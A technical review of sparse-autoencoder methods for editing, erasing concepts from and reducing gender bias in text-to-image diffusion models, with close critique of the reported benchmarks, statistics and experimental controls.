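Kamenetsky and colleagues tested SAEdit on 63 Flux portraits, made from 21 prompts with three starting noises each. In separate edits, they made each person smile, laugh, look surprised, look older, look younger and have curly hair, and they also gave the men beards or made them bald. Each method applied these 432 edits at three to five strengths, producing at least 1,296 images.

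They used two measures:

- **LPIPS** is a distance between two images, computed from the internal features of an image-recognition network. A lower value means that more of the original picture remains.
- **VQA score** is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows a given text. Kamenetsky and colleagues report the gain, which is the edited image's score minus the original's for the same text.

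The main rivals work inside the denoiser. The weights that Concept Sliders trains for each attribute form a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact change ΔW to the denoiser's weights W₀, which the slider s scales:

W = W₀ + sΔW

*FluxSpace* (Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag, 2025) requires no training. The user types a keyword such as "eyeglasses", and the method alters Flux's internal activations. Flux Kontext, a version of Flux that edits a picture according to an instruction, has no strength setting, so Kamenetsky and colleagues varied either its guidance scale or the wording of the instruction, from "make the person balding" to "make the person completely bald". They also tested AttributeControl.

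SAEdit had the best trade-off between VQA gain and LPIPS when tested at several strengths, even compared with sliders trained for a single attribute. In an ablation, which tests what each part of a method contributes, a direction from one pair gave much weaker edits than one from 100 pairs. Adding the schedule kept the edits about as strong and preserved more of the picture at intermediate strengths.

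In a user study, participants saw the same edit at three strengths from SAEdit and from one rival method, and chose between the two methods. The study used 20 of the edits and collected 390 comparisons. The table shows how often participants preferred SAEdit.

| Rival | Preserving the image | Matching the prompt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Kontext, varying guidance | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Flux Kontext, varying wording | 60% | 68% | 70% |
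| Concept Sliders, trained for Flux | 71% | 67% | 71% |
| FluxSpace | 59% | 92% | 93% |

If the comparisons were evenly divided, each rival was in about 98 of them, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. The 59% and 60% for preserving the image could therefore be due to chance, but the overall preferences are clear. FluxSpace probably preserved images well because it changed them so little. The question about matching the prompt asked which edits were "clearer and more gradual", so the answers don't show whether people preferred a slider for its smoothness or its strength.

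Every test image is a portrait of one person, and every attribute tested concerns the face or hair. The only evidence for editing one of two people, or for changing seasons and the shapes of objects, is selected examples. The test includes adding beards only to men, so it doesn't cover one of SAEdit's known failures, adding a beard to a woman.

### The same direction without an autoencoder

None of these results isolates the contribution of the SAE. Isolating it would require a comparison with a direction computed from the same 100 pairs directly in T5's own space. The comparison should use the same word and schedule for both directions, and enough strengths to draw the whole trade-off curve. Kamenetsky and colleagues show edits with a raw T5 direction only as examples, and their quantitative ablation doesn't include a version without the SAE.

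*Token-to-Token Alignment of Text Embeddings for Semantic Blending* (Huberman, Mokady and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with SAEdit, gives another reason why raw embeddings can blend badly. It argues that the embeddings already have the structure needed for blending, but corresponding words often sit at different positions. Blending "A man holding a black cat" with "A ginger cat is being held by a man" position by position therefore mixes the man with the cat.

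Their method has a language model rewrite both prompts in the same format, with corresponding details in the same order. It then matches tokens by the similarity of their vectors, and replaces each target token's partner with a weighted average of the source tokens that resemble it. With a_j for that average and b_j for the target token, the blend is

(1 − α)a_j + αb_j

where α runs from 0 to 1. This produced smooth transitions in FLUX.2 without an SAE. A fair test of SAEdit would therefore compare it with aligned raw embeddings, since misaligned ones may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with sparsity.

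Ekin and Gandelsman come closest to the missing comparison. They steer Flux with raw T5 directions from 100 prompt pairs and compare the result with SAEdit on 198 prompts. The table gives VQA gain, where higher is better, followed by DreamSim distance, where lower means less change. It also includes two methods built on Flux Kontext. SliderEdit uses a single low-rank adapter to turn any editing instruction into a slider (Adobe Research, 2026). Kontinuous Kontext gives the model the edit strength as an extra input and trains it on examples labelled by strength (*SliderEdit++*, 2026).

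| Method and image model | Local edits | Style | Whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEdit, Flux | 0.32 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Raw T5 direction, Flux | 0.43 / 0.16 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.60 / 0.32 |
| Concept Sliders, Flux | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.23 |
| FluxSpace, Flux | 0.22 / 0.07 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.04 |
| SliderEdit, Flux Kontext | 0.68 / 0.26 | 0.77 / 0.33 | 0.80 / 0.34 |
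| Kontinuous Kontext, Flux Kontext | 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.25 | 0.59 / 0.25 |
| Raw text direction, Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.63 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.24 |

SAEdit barely changes the style of a picture. It does better on local edits, where it achieves three quarters of the raw direction's gain for a little over half the distance. These edits include rust and wetness as well as smiles and age, so they cover more than the portraits on which SAEdit did so well.

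The two methods also differ in more than the SAE. Ekin and Gandelsman used SAEdit's released code, but had a language model write most of its prompt pairs because they found no clear instructions for making them. They chose the strengths for their own method with an automatic search, but don't report the strength they used for SAEdit. A stronger setting might have closed the gap in VQA gain while changing the picture more.

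Comparing methods at the same distance would show that trade-off. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for several SAEs inside the denoiser. It steers with each one at several strengths, then interpolates to estimate how well the images match the target prompt at LPIPS distances of 0.15 and 0.25. This test did not distinguish the SAE designs.

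Ekin and Gandelsman also measured the cosine similarity between their directions and SAEdit's. It was 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime", so the vectors were almost at right angles, and SAEdit is not just producing a cleaner version of the same raw direction. For "anime", this may be because SAEdit's direction hardly works, given its results on style. For "smile", the two directions could share a small effective part. If each had a component of 0.17 along a common smile direction and the rest were unrelated, their cosine similarity would be 0.17² ≈ 0.03. The denoiser may also draw a smile in response to several different directions.

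### Even steps along the slider

A useful slider also needs to change the picture at a steady rate. *UniSlider* (Serrano-Lozano, Ceylan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a slider can fail to do this: dead zones, where moving it does almost nothing; jumps, where a small movement changes a lot; and reversals, where moving it forward partly undoes the edit. SAEdit's main test uses three to five strengths, which is too few to rule out these failures.

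Ekin and Gandelsman used six strengths and a measure called MID. For each step between neighbouring strengths, they compute the step's share of the total change in VQA score, p_i, and its share of the total LPIPS change, q_i. Then

MID = ½ Σ|p_i − q_i|

SAEdit had a MID of 0.36, where lower is better, compared with 0.33 for FluxSpace, 0.39 for the raw T5 direction and 0.41 for Concept Sliders. But MID only measures whether the attribute and the picture change together. If all the change came in a single jump, p and q would be identical and the slider would score a perfect 0. FluxSpace, which scored best, also made the weakest edits.

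Serrano-Lozano and colleagues measured evenness directly on 300 edits. They did not test SAEdit, but tested a method listed as "Diff. Steering", which appears to be Ekin and Gandelsman's. It had the second-highest edit score, 0.710 compared with 0.799 for UniSlider, but at the slider's lowest setting its pictures differed most from the input (an error of 0.151, compared with 0.018). One likely reason is that in editing models, Ekin and Gandelsman first apply the whole edit and then steer backwards, which does not necessarily restore the original picture.

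Rescaling the slider can correct uneven steps after the direction has been found. Suppose strengths of 0, 1, 2 and 3 put the picture at distances of 0, 0.02, 0.20 and 0.24 from the original. Half the total distance is 0.12, which falls between strengths 1 and 2, so the middle of the slider should correspond to a strength of about 1.6. This works only if the distance never falls as the strength rises. Serrano-Lozano and colleagues train their adapter to prevent such reversals before they rescale the slider. Ekin and Gandelsman's search also spaces the strengths by how much the picture changes, and takes about 14 images and 26 seconds per prompt.

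### Editing real photographs

SAEdit can also edit a photograph. Inversion first finds starting noise that reproduces the photograph, roughly by running the denoising steps backwards. Kamenetsky and colleagues then edit the relevant word in the prompt and generate the picture again. In their examples, people laugh, cry or grow older while their faces and backgrounds stay recognizable. The researchers don't measure how often this works, and any error in the inversion adds to the SAE's reconstruction error.

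Newer editing models take the photograph itself as an input, so they don't need inversion. Huberman and colleagues use these models by captioning the photograph and blending the caption's embedding with the embedding of the desired description.

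## Removing concepts and reducing gender bias

Removing a concept is difficult because concepts share features. Tian and colleagues point out that "nudity" and "person" both use features for the human body, so switching off everything that "nudity" activates also makes the model worse at drawing clothed people. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes how suppressing one concept weakens related ones.

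Interpret then Deactivate, by Tian and colleagues, has two safeguards. It changes only the features of a target concept that are not shared with a list of concepts to keep, and it edits a prompt only if a test detects a target concept in it.

### Features that only the target uses

The method chooses the features to change as follows:

1. Run the target's name through the text encoder and the SAE, and record each feature's highest activation on any token of the name.
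2. Keep the features with the highest activations.
3. Do the same for every concept on the keep list.
4. Remove from the target's set every feature that also appears in the set of a concept on the keep list.

If the strongest features are {12, 40, 77} for "nudity" and {12, 40} for "person", then

{12, 40, 77} \ {12, 40} = {77}

and the method changes only feature 77. With several targets, it changes the union of their sets. Adding a target requires no further training and no extra time per image. CPE, a rival method that adds small trained modules to the denoiser's cross-attention layers, needs a new set of modules for each target.

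For celebrities, the keep list contained 100 other celebrities and 1,000 captions of everyday photographs. Bill Clinton was a target, while Bill Murray and Bill Nye were on the keep list. Because each CLIP token attends only to earlier tokens, "Bill" gets the same vector for all three men in otherwise identical sentences. The features for "Bill" therefore tend to drop out of the target's set, leaving those that respond to "Clinton" after "Bill".

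The keep list protects only the concepts on it. Feature 77 might also matter for classical sculpture, for example, and the method would then damage images of sculptures unless the list included them. But each concept added to the list can remove features from the target's set. If "swimsuit" is on the list and also activates feature 77, the set for "nudity" is empty and the method can't remove anything.

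For each prompt, the method multiplies the activation of each chosen feature by a number m and decodes the result. To "deactivate" a feature, Tian and colleagues use negative values of m rather than 0. They found that −2 was enough for celebrities and artists, but nudity needed −4. At m = −2, an activation of 4 becomes −8, so the edit pushes the vector well past the point where the feature is absent.

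### Deciding whether to edit a prompt

Passing a prompt through the SAE changes it even if none of the chosen features is active, because the decoder's output replaces the original vector. The second safeguard avoids this by comparing the original vector x with the edited reconstruction x̂′. Write r for the ordinary reconstruction error, z_f for the activation of feature f, w_f for its decoder direction and F for the set of chosen features. Then

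x − x̂′ = r + (1 − m) Σ_{f∈F} z_f w_f

If the prompt contains no target, the sum is zero and only r remains. Suppose that r has a squared length of 10, and that a target prompt activates one chosen feature with strength 4, whose direction has length one and is at right angles to r. At m = −2, the edit adds a vector of length 3 × 4 = 12, so the squared difference is 10 + 144 = 154. For the prompt with no target it is 10, so a threshold of 50 would separate the two. The method should therefore edit a prompt when the squared difference is above the threshold and otherwise use the original vector.

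The paper's formula seems to have the inequality reversed. It sets the classifier's output to 1 when the difference is below the threshold, but the surrounding text implies that 1 means a target is present. The paper's tests fit the opposite rule. The classifier became more accurate as m became more negative, as the equation predicts if targets have the larger differences. It was least accurate on prompts unlike the SAE's training texts. Such prompts have a large r, so they can exceed the threshold without containing a target. Under the printed rule, a large r would have made them easier to classify as harmless. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction of the inequality on a few known prompts.

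A harmless prompt is most likely to fail this test when the SAE reconstructs it badly, and the method then replaces the prompt with that bad reconstruction. Adding r back after the edit, as Daujotas did, would help because it leaves a prompt with no active target features unchanged. It would also help to apply the threshold to the activations of the chosen features instead of the total difference, since an unfamiliar prompt won't necessarily activate them.

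Tian and colleagues also compared SAEs with 32,768 to 524,288 features and found that larger ones separated targets from other prompts better. They suggest that a larger SAE learns finer-grained features, though memorizing the names could have the same effect.

### Celebrities and artistic styles

In their main experiment, Tian and colleagues removed 50 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 at once. They put each name into five prompt templates, such as "A portrait of [name]", and generated pictures from five starting noises per prompt. They then used a celebrity-recognition network to identify the person in each picture. To measure side effects, they used 100 other celebrities and 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users. On the user prompts, they calculated the FID between each edited model's pictures and the original model's, so an unchanged model would score 0.

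The table compares the method with CPE, with MACE and ESD-x, which modify the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and with AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts.

| Method | 50 targets recognized | 100 others recognized | FID on user prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret then Deactivate | 0.00% | 89.12% | 0.91 |
| CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 4.18 |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% | 11.10 |
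| ESD-x | 7.30% | 10.39% | 9.46 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00% | 2.84% | 63.61 |

The unmodified model also scored 89.12% on the 100 other celebrities. This exact match and a distance of zero from the original images on a related measure suggest that the images were identical, meaning the classifier passed those prompts through unedited.

The FID on user prompts should be read the same way. With m below −2, the classifier correctly left over 95% of these prompts alone, so nearly all the pictures in the comparison were identical to the originals. The FID of 0.91 is therefore weak evidence about the few hundred pictures that may have changed, some of which could be badly damaged. Measuring side effects on only the edited prompts would show whether they are. A run with the classifier switched off would show how much the choice of features contributes by itself, but Tian and colleagues don't report one.

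Leaving ordinary prompts unedited benefits users who want those prompts to work as before, whatever the reason. But the test conditions favoured the classifier, because the SAE's training texts included the names of all 50 targets and all 100 other celebrities. Those 100 also made up most of the named concepts on the keep list. Only the user prompts were new to the SAE. The paper's title uses the phrase "zero-shot classifier", which is accurate in that nobody trained a separate classifier, but the names to be detected were already in the SAE's training texts. The results don't show how well the method would remove a celebrity whose name was missing from those texts, or one whom the prompt describes without naming.

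The same SAE removed 100 artists' styles. The CLIP score between the pictures and the prompts naming those artists fell from 29.72 to 19.88, while the score for 100 other artists stayed at 29.02. The FID on user prompts was 1.07, compared with 5.72 for CPE and 16.70 for MACE. A low CLIP score is weaker evidence of removal than failed face recognition, because any unrelated picture would also score low. In one of the paper's examples, removing a style produced a photo of a person although the original picture had no people.

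### Explicit content

To remove nudity, Tian and colleagues trained a second SAE on captions of everyday photographs and 10,000 user prompts that a classifier had rated as probably explicit. They targeted the concepts "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". They then generated pictures from the I2P prompts and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic detector.

The method reduced the count from 743 to 18. The count includes feet, armpits and bellies, which many people would not consider explicit, so the table totals the more sensitive categories separately. All totals are sums of the individual categories, because several totals printed in the paper don't match their rows. For example, the paper gives the original model's total as 73, but its row adds up to 743. The last column gives the CLIP score on everyday captions.

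| Method | All detections | Buttocks, breasts and genitals | CLIP score, everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 743 | 362 | 31.02 |
| MACE | 109 | 34 | 29.41 |
| CPE | 40 | 14 | 31.19 |
| AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 | 28.14 |
| Interpret then Deactivate | 18 | 13 | 30.42 |

On the sensitive categories, the method does about as well as CPE and worse than AdvUnlearn, although AdvUnlearn damages ordinary pictures more. Of the 18 detections that remain after the edit, ten are of male genitals. The original model had seven, so the edit did not reduce detections in that category.

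The method also preserves unrelated images less well when it removes nudity than when it removes celebrities. The CLIP score on everyday captions stayed at 31.02 when it removed celebrities but fell by 0.6 when it removed nudity. Concept Steerers, which edits every prompt, lost about as much (0.5) in its own test. The method's score probably fell for nudity because the classifier misclassifies ordinary descriptions of people as nudity more often than it misclassifies one name as another, so the method edits more harmless captions.

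Tian and colleagues also tested their method on adversarial prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack succeeded 12.61% of the time against their method, compared with 21.13% for AdvUnlearn, 66.90% for MACE and 76.05% for ESD. The methods may not all have been tested on the same prompts, because 12.61% does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of the benchmark's 142 prompts, while the other three figures do.

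An attacker who knew about the classifier could also design a prompt that produces nudity but scores below the threshold. Such a prompt would reach the denoiser unedited. The paper does not include an attack designed to do this.

Detecting a concept also proved easier than removing it. SAEs at every layer of the text encoder could distinguish prompts containing the target concept from other prompts, with at least 96% accuracy on the user prompts. But when the target was "nudity", the diffusion model still generated exposed chests after edits at some early layers.

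### Removing a concept that overlaps with others

Set subtraction treats a feature as either shared or not, but decoder directions can overlap even when the features are different. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, deal with this overlap directly. They subtract the target's features from a vector, pass the result back through the SAE and note which other features changed most. They then remove from the edit any part that lies along those features' directions. If d is the vector that the target's features contribute and P projects onto the directions to protect, the method subtracts a multiple of

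d* = (I − P)d

In the toy SAE from the first section, "elderly" had the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "neon" had (1, 0). To remove elderly while protecting neon, the method subtracts only (0, 0.8) for each unit of elderly. This leaves the neon reading unchanged, but (0.6, 0) of each unit remains in the vector. The more a target overlaps with a protected feature, the more of the target remains.

Shi and colleagues subtract the edit from the original vector, so a prompt that doesn't activate the target's features stays unchanged without a separate classifier. On I2P, they report that detections fell from 646 to 5. They also report an FID of 1.15, compared with 16.64 for the next best method. These two FID figures may measure different things, because the paper describes FID as a distance from the original model's pictures, but 16.64 is close to what unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually scores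 against real photographs.

In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) change only one feature of the text embedding instead of making a broad edit. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, this left 17 detections, down from 646 for the unedited model. Such counts are comparable only within one paper, since Tian and colleagues counted 743 for the unedited model in their tests.

Training can also reduce the overlap. Yun and Han (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, note that training an SAE mainly to reconstruct vectors does not explicitly encourage separate features for related concepts. They add a contrastive loss that separates different concepts. *SAEmnesia* uses labelled concepts during training to tie each one to a single feature, and reports accuracy 28.4% better than an earlier SAE method when removing nine objects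 in sequence. Earlier SAE work includes *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which edits the denoiser instead.

### A gender direction for each profession

Reducing gender bias requires a different kind of edit. The prompt "a photo of a person who works as a plumber" has no gender word to remove, yet the model may draw a man nearly every time. SAE Debias, a method by Wu and colleagues, looks for the association between a profession and a gender in the text encoder and subtracts some of it.

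The training biographies cover 28 professions, and each has a gender label inferred from the pronouns in the text. For each profession P, the method averages the SAE activations of the men's biographies and of the women's, and takes the difference:

Δ_P = μ_male − μ_female

If two features average (2.0, 0.5) for male physicians and (1.2, 0.9) for female ones, then Δ_P is (0.8, −0.4). The method decodes this difference and adds a small multiple γ of it to the job word's vector x inside the text encoder:

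x′ = x + γ W_dec Δ_P

With γ = −0.1, the two activations change by −0.08 and +0.04.

Wu and colleagues tested 83 professions, so at least 55 of them had no direction of their own. For these, the method compares the job word's activations with each of the 28 stored directions by cosine similarity. It then averages the directions, giving more weight to those with higher similarity:

w_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

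Here s_i is the similarity to direction i, and a smaller T concentrates the weight on the best matches.

The biographies keep their names and pronouns, so the difference may mostly represent "he" versus "she" rather than anything about physicians. A bigger problem is that Δ_P always points from female to male and γ is always negative, so the formula pushes every profession towards women. That should reduce the bias for plumbers, but it would worsen the bias for nurses if the model already draws them as women. The paper describes no rule for reversing the sign.

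### How much the bias changed

For each profession, Wu and colleagues generated ten pictures from a gender-neutral prompt and asked BLIP-2, a vision-language model, whether the person looked male or female. Their skew measure is the share of pictures showing the more common gender, averaged over all professions:

Skew = average over professions of max(N_male, N_female) / 10

A skew of 100% means that all the pictures for any given profession show the same gender. The lowest realistic value is about 62.3%, which a model would score on average if it chose each person's gender by a fair coin flip. This is higher than 50% because ten pictures rarely split five to five. The third column of figures gives the share of the gap between the original skew and 62.3% that the method closed.

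| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Gap closed | Inception Score before | Inception Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.18% | 83.49% | 7% | 16.10 | 15.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.25% | 81.93% | 6% | 14.93 | 14.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.01% | 82.53% | 2% | 14.69 | 14.70 |
| SDXL | 93.98% | 87.95% | 19% | 13.79 | 10.25 |

The abstract says that the method "substantially reduces gender bias", but in the three older models the more common gender still appears in more than 80% of pictures. With ten pictures for each of 83 professions, the average can vary by about a point by chance, so the drops of 0.5 to 1.7 points could be mostly noise.

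SDXL's drop of six points is too large to dismiss in this way, but its picture quality also fell. Its Inception Score, which is higher when an image classifier recognizes the pictures confidently and the set is varied, fell by about a quarter. The CLIP score stayed about the same in all four models. BLIP-2 had to answer "male" or "female" even when a picture was unclear, so some of the improvement could come from people whose gender had become harder to judge.

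An ablation raises further doubt about the cause. Wu and colleagues replaced the difference between men and women with the average of both, which represents the profession without explicitly contrasting the genders. The average gave a skew of 81.52% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, slightly better than the gender direction's 81.93%, and 82.77% on version 2.1, slightly worse than the gender direction's 82.53%. The gender direction was clearly better only on version 1.4, at 83.49% compared with 84.94%. A small shift in some other direction may therefore work nearly as well, and a random direction of the same length would be a useful baseline.

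Wu and colleagues also checked whether the edit overrode a gender stated in the prompt, as in "a photo of a woman who works as a plumber". In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit reduced the share of pictures with the wrong gender from 0.84% to 0.06%. In SDXL, it raised the share from zero to 0.96%, mostly because prompts for men produced women, which is consistent with the edit pushing towards women in every profession.

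Results for a rival method, Prompt Debias, show that reducing gender skew can conflict with following prompts that state a gender. Prompt Debias corrects the text embedding with a projection calibrated on chosen prompts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 it reached a skew of 76.57%, which is better than SAE Debias, although the SAE Debias paper claims the best skew on every model. But when the prompt stated a gender, 11.39% of its pictures showed the wrong one. On version 1.4, nearly every prompt for a woman produced a man.

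A projection would avoid the problem with the sign. If u is a gender direction of length one, then

x′ = x − (x · u)u

removes whatever lies along it, whether that points towards men or women. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds a projection from an SAE's encoder weights and reports fairer results for vision-language models on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and FairFace. In an image model, though, a neutral text embedding leaves the choice of gender to the denoiser, which has its own biases from its training pictures. Steering each picture at random towards either men or women would control the proportions more directly.

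### What a binary measure leaves out

Every person in these tests is classified as male or female. The biographies' labels come from pronouns, and BLIP-2 picks one of two answers based on appearance, so non-binary people are missing from both the training data and the results. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the structure of the biography data.

The skew measure also ignores which gender is more common. If an edit changes a model's output from eight male plumbers in ten to eight female plumbers in ten, the score stays the same. The average over professions could also hide nurses becoming more uniformly female while plumbers become more mixed. Reporting the share of women in each profession before and after the edit would show both kinds of change. None of these scores covers race or age, or differences in how the pictures portray men and women in the same job,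 such as their clothes or apparent seniority.

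## Testing whether steering works

Most of the evidence for steering with single labelled features is example images, which show that an edit can work but not how often. Olson and colleagues went beyond examples for the Stable Diffusion 1.4 features they had labelled automatically. Using 100 prompt-label pairs, they measured the CLIP similarity between images and texts before and after steering.

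| Image | Prompt alone | Prompt plus label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.264 | missing |
| Steered | 0.216 | 0.228 |

Adding the label to the prompt raises the steered images' similarity score by 0.012. Olson and colleagues describe this as a 5.8% increase, with p below 0.0001, and conclude that the features are semantically meaningful. But steering had already lowered the images' similarity to the original prompt by 0.048, four times as much. Some drop is expected, because a portrait with sunglasses matches a prompt that doesn't mention them slightly less well. However, the labelled prompt should fully describe the steered image, and the score is still 0.036 below that of the unsteered images with the original prompt. Steering probably removed or damaged other things described in the prompt.

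The empty cell matters more. Without the original image's score for the labelled prompt, we can't tell whether steering produced the gain. Adding a word such as "neon" might raise the score of almost any image in this collection. The effect of steering on the response to the label is

[S(steered, labelled) − S(steered, plain)] − [S(original, labelled) − S(original, plain)]

where S is the similarity and "plain" means the prompt alone. If the missing score were 0.276, the original images would also gain 0.012 from the label, and the effect would be zero. If it were 0.260, the effect would be 0.016.

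Directly comparing how well the steered and original images match the labelled prompt looks worse for steering. The steered images match it better only if the original images' missing score is below 0.228. Adding one keyword to the prompt would then have to lower the original images' score by more than 0.036, which seems unlikely. Scoring both sets of images against the label alone, such as "elderly", would be a cleaner test because damage to the rest of the scene would affect the scores less.

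The small p-value means that an average gain of zero is implausible, but it doesn't mean that most edits worked. With 100 pairs, an average gain of 0.012 gives p = 0.0001 if the individual gains have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If those gains are also normally distributed, about a third of the pairs got worse. The measured gain could also be too small because CLIP processes at most 77 tokens. Midjourney prompts can be long, so a label at the end of one may be cut off.

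### A fuller test

A test that avoids these problems could run as follows:

1. Choose the features before seeing any results, and use prompts that played no part in labelling them.
2. Generate each image with and without steering from the same starting noise, at several strengths.
3. Repeat the edits with a randomly chosen feature and with a random direction of the same length.
4. Choose the best strength on half of the prompts and report results on the other half.
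5. Measure the intended attribute separately from everything else in the image.
6. Report how often each feature succeeds, as well as the average over all features.

Testing 50 features with 40 prompts, four strengths and three directions requires 24,000 steered images. At three seconds per image, generating them takes about 20 hours on one graphics card. Including negative strengths would also test whether steering can remove a feature's concept from an image.

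To make the random direction, draw a vector g of independent, normally distributed numbers and rescale it to the length of the feature's decoder direction w_f:

r = ‖w_f‖ g / ‖g‖

Adding a random vector of the same size as the steering vector shows what a change of that size does regardless of its direction. This control may be too weak, because real text embeddings hardly vary along most random directions, and the denoiser may respond to those directions weakly or erratically. A random SAE feature is a stricter control because its direction is learned from real embeddings. Olson and colleagues compared SAE features with random vectors in their study of the image encoder DINOv2, but their steering test has no such control.

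A control can show whether an edit's effect depends on the feature chosen. In one experiment, *D-Scope*, which works on features inside the denoiser, suppressed ten artistic styles using one feature for each. It counted an edit as successful if a classifier no longer recognized the style. As a control, it applied the edit meant for a different style. With the SAE selected for the image model SANA-Sprint, the right feature succeeded 53.8% of the time and the wrong one 3.5%. The classifier also failed to recognize the style in 3.5% of the unedited images, so the wrong feature had no measurable effect.

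Another SAE for the same model had a higher success rate, 89.0%, but much of that apparent success came from damage to the images. Steering with the wrong feature also counted as a success 49.5% of the time, and an object classifier recognized the subject in only 57.8% of plain images after the edit.

Steering with the wrong feature is an incomplete control. The edit applies only where its feature is active above a threshold, and a watercolour feature may rarely reach that threshold on a prompt for a mosaic. The wrong feature may therefore have done nothing because the edit was seldom applied. Adding a random direction every time, with no threshold, would test the effect of the edit itself.

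Random controls are also useful for testing a rule that selects features. Arad and colleagues discarded language-model features that had little effect on the output. As a control, they discarded random sets of the same size, which brought no significant improvement. *REINS* (2026), another language-model method, uses a similar control, switching off the same number of features chosen without labels.

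### Success for each feature

In the *D-Scope* experiment, the edits removed the target style 53.8% of the time on average, but hardly any of the ten styles had a rate close to that. The edits removed Mosaic, Pencil Drawing and Van Gogh every time, but removed Neon Lines, Pop Art and Red Blue Ink at most 5% of the time. In a second image model, Nitro-1-PixArt, the average was 44.0%, and the rates for individual styles were quite different. Neon Lines rose from 2.5% to 90%, while Ukiyoe, a Japanese print style, fell from 75% to 2.5%. A user who wants to remove one style therefore needs the removal rate for that style in the image model they are using.

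Choosing features because they are easy to interpret may not help much with steering. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* scored all 65,536 features of an SAE for CLIP's image encoder on interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measured how well a feature's activations matched a concept. To score steerability, the researchers raised the feature's activation while a vision-language model described a blank white picture in one word, then compared that word with the concept.

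About 18.8% of the features scored above average for both interpretability and steerability. Overall, 38.7% were above average for interpretability and 43.9% for steerability, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect 0.387 × 0.439, or 17.0%, to be above average for both. Interpretable features were therefore only slightly more likely than others to steer well. Because the threshold is the average, a feature that passes both may still not be good enough to use.

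### The attribute and everything else

A single score can hide a trade-off between making the edit and preserving the rest of the image. The main *D-Scope* benchmark has 1,000 cases, such as turning a green dress red or opening a closed umbrella. A segmentation model outlines the object in the original image. SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, then measures how much closer steering brings that region to the target description, while LPIPS measures the change outside it. In one example, raising the steering strength from 0.15 to 0.30 did not further improve the match inside the region but nearly doubled the change outside it.

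An outline doesn't help with a style that should affect the whole image. *SteeringDiffusion* (2026) instead uses three CLIP measures: similarity to the unsteered image, similarity to the prompt, and the increase in similarity to a set of reference images in the target style. The last measure counts decreases as zero, which biases it upwards. If an edit changed the similarity at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the reported average would still be about 0.4σ. The measure should count decreases as negative, or at least be reported next to its value for a random direction.

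The choice of strength can create a similar bias. For each case, the *D-Scope* benchmark tries ten strengths and reports the one with the highest SigLIP 2 gain. If an edit had no real effect and the ten scores varied independently around zero, the best would still average about 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Scores at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the real bias is probably smaller, but the benchmark doesn't test a random direction, which would show how large it is. Choosing the strength on separate prompts avoids this bias.

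A blind judge provides a stricter test of the attribute itself than a similarity score does. The judge sees the original and steered images in random order, without the feature's label, and picks the difference from a list of five labels. The wrong options should be plausible, so "elderly" might appear with "bearded", "tired", "blonde hair" and "sunglasses". Guessing gives 8 correct answers out of 40 on average, and 13 or more about 4% of the time. If someone tested 50 useless features, about two would reach 13 by luck, so the passing score should rise with the number of features tested.

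### Baselines an SAE should beat

Controls show whether a feature does something specific. They don't show that anyone needed an SAE to do it, which requires comparing the SAE with simpler methods:

| Baseline | How to run it | What an SAE should add |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Type "an elderly chef" and keep the starting noise | Finer control of strength, with fewer other changes |
| Negative prompt | Put the unwanted attribute in the negative prompt | More complete removal, or less damage |
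| Raw embedding | Add a multiple of the concept's own text embedding, minus an average embedding | A cleaner direction |
| Difference of means | Average the embeddings of prompts with and without the attribute, and add a multiple of the difference | A cleaner direction, or one that needs no prompt pairs |

Each baseline should get the same tuning as the SAE, and the comparison is fairest when every method changes the rest of the image by the same amount.

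Olson and colleagues did not compare their steering with any of these. Kim and Ghadiyaram did compare theirs with a negative prompt, which removed most nudity from images generated from ordinary prompts without an SAE. Kamenetsky and colleagues compared SAEdit with a raw T5 direction, but only in example images.

The *D-Scope* benchmark includes two of the baselines, though its edits act inside the denoiser. One baseline generates a new image from a reworded prompt with the same noise. The other averages the activations in the object's region before and after the rewording, subtracts the first average from the second, and steers with the difference. The table gives the gain inside the region, then the change outside it. The SAE has the highest gain on SANA-Sprint.

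| Edit | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompt | 0.038 / 0.393 | 0.036 / 0.290 |
| Difference of means | 0.039 / 0.147 | 0.029 / 0.060 |
| One SAE feature | 0.033 / 0.166 | 0.022 / 0.052 |

On SANA-Sprint, the difference of means beats the SAE feature on both measures. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it has a larger gain but changes slightly more of the surroundings. *D-Scope* calls this baseline an "oracle" because it uses an image generated from the target prompt. But anyone who can type that prompt can generate the image, so the baseline just requires one extra image per edit. An SAE feature, by contrast, can be reused on many images without a new pair for each.

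Rewording the prompt matches the largest gain on SANA-Sprint but changes the object's surroundings more than twice as much as either steering method. This is partly because the outline confines both steering methods to the object, while a reworded prompt affects the whole image.

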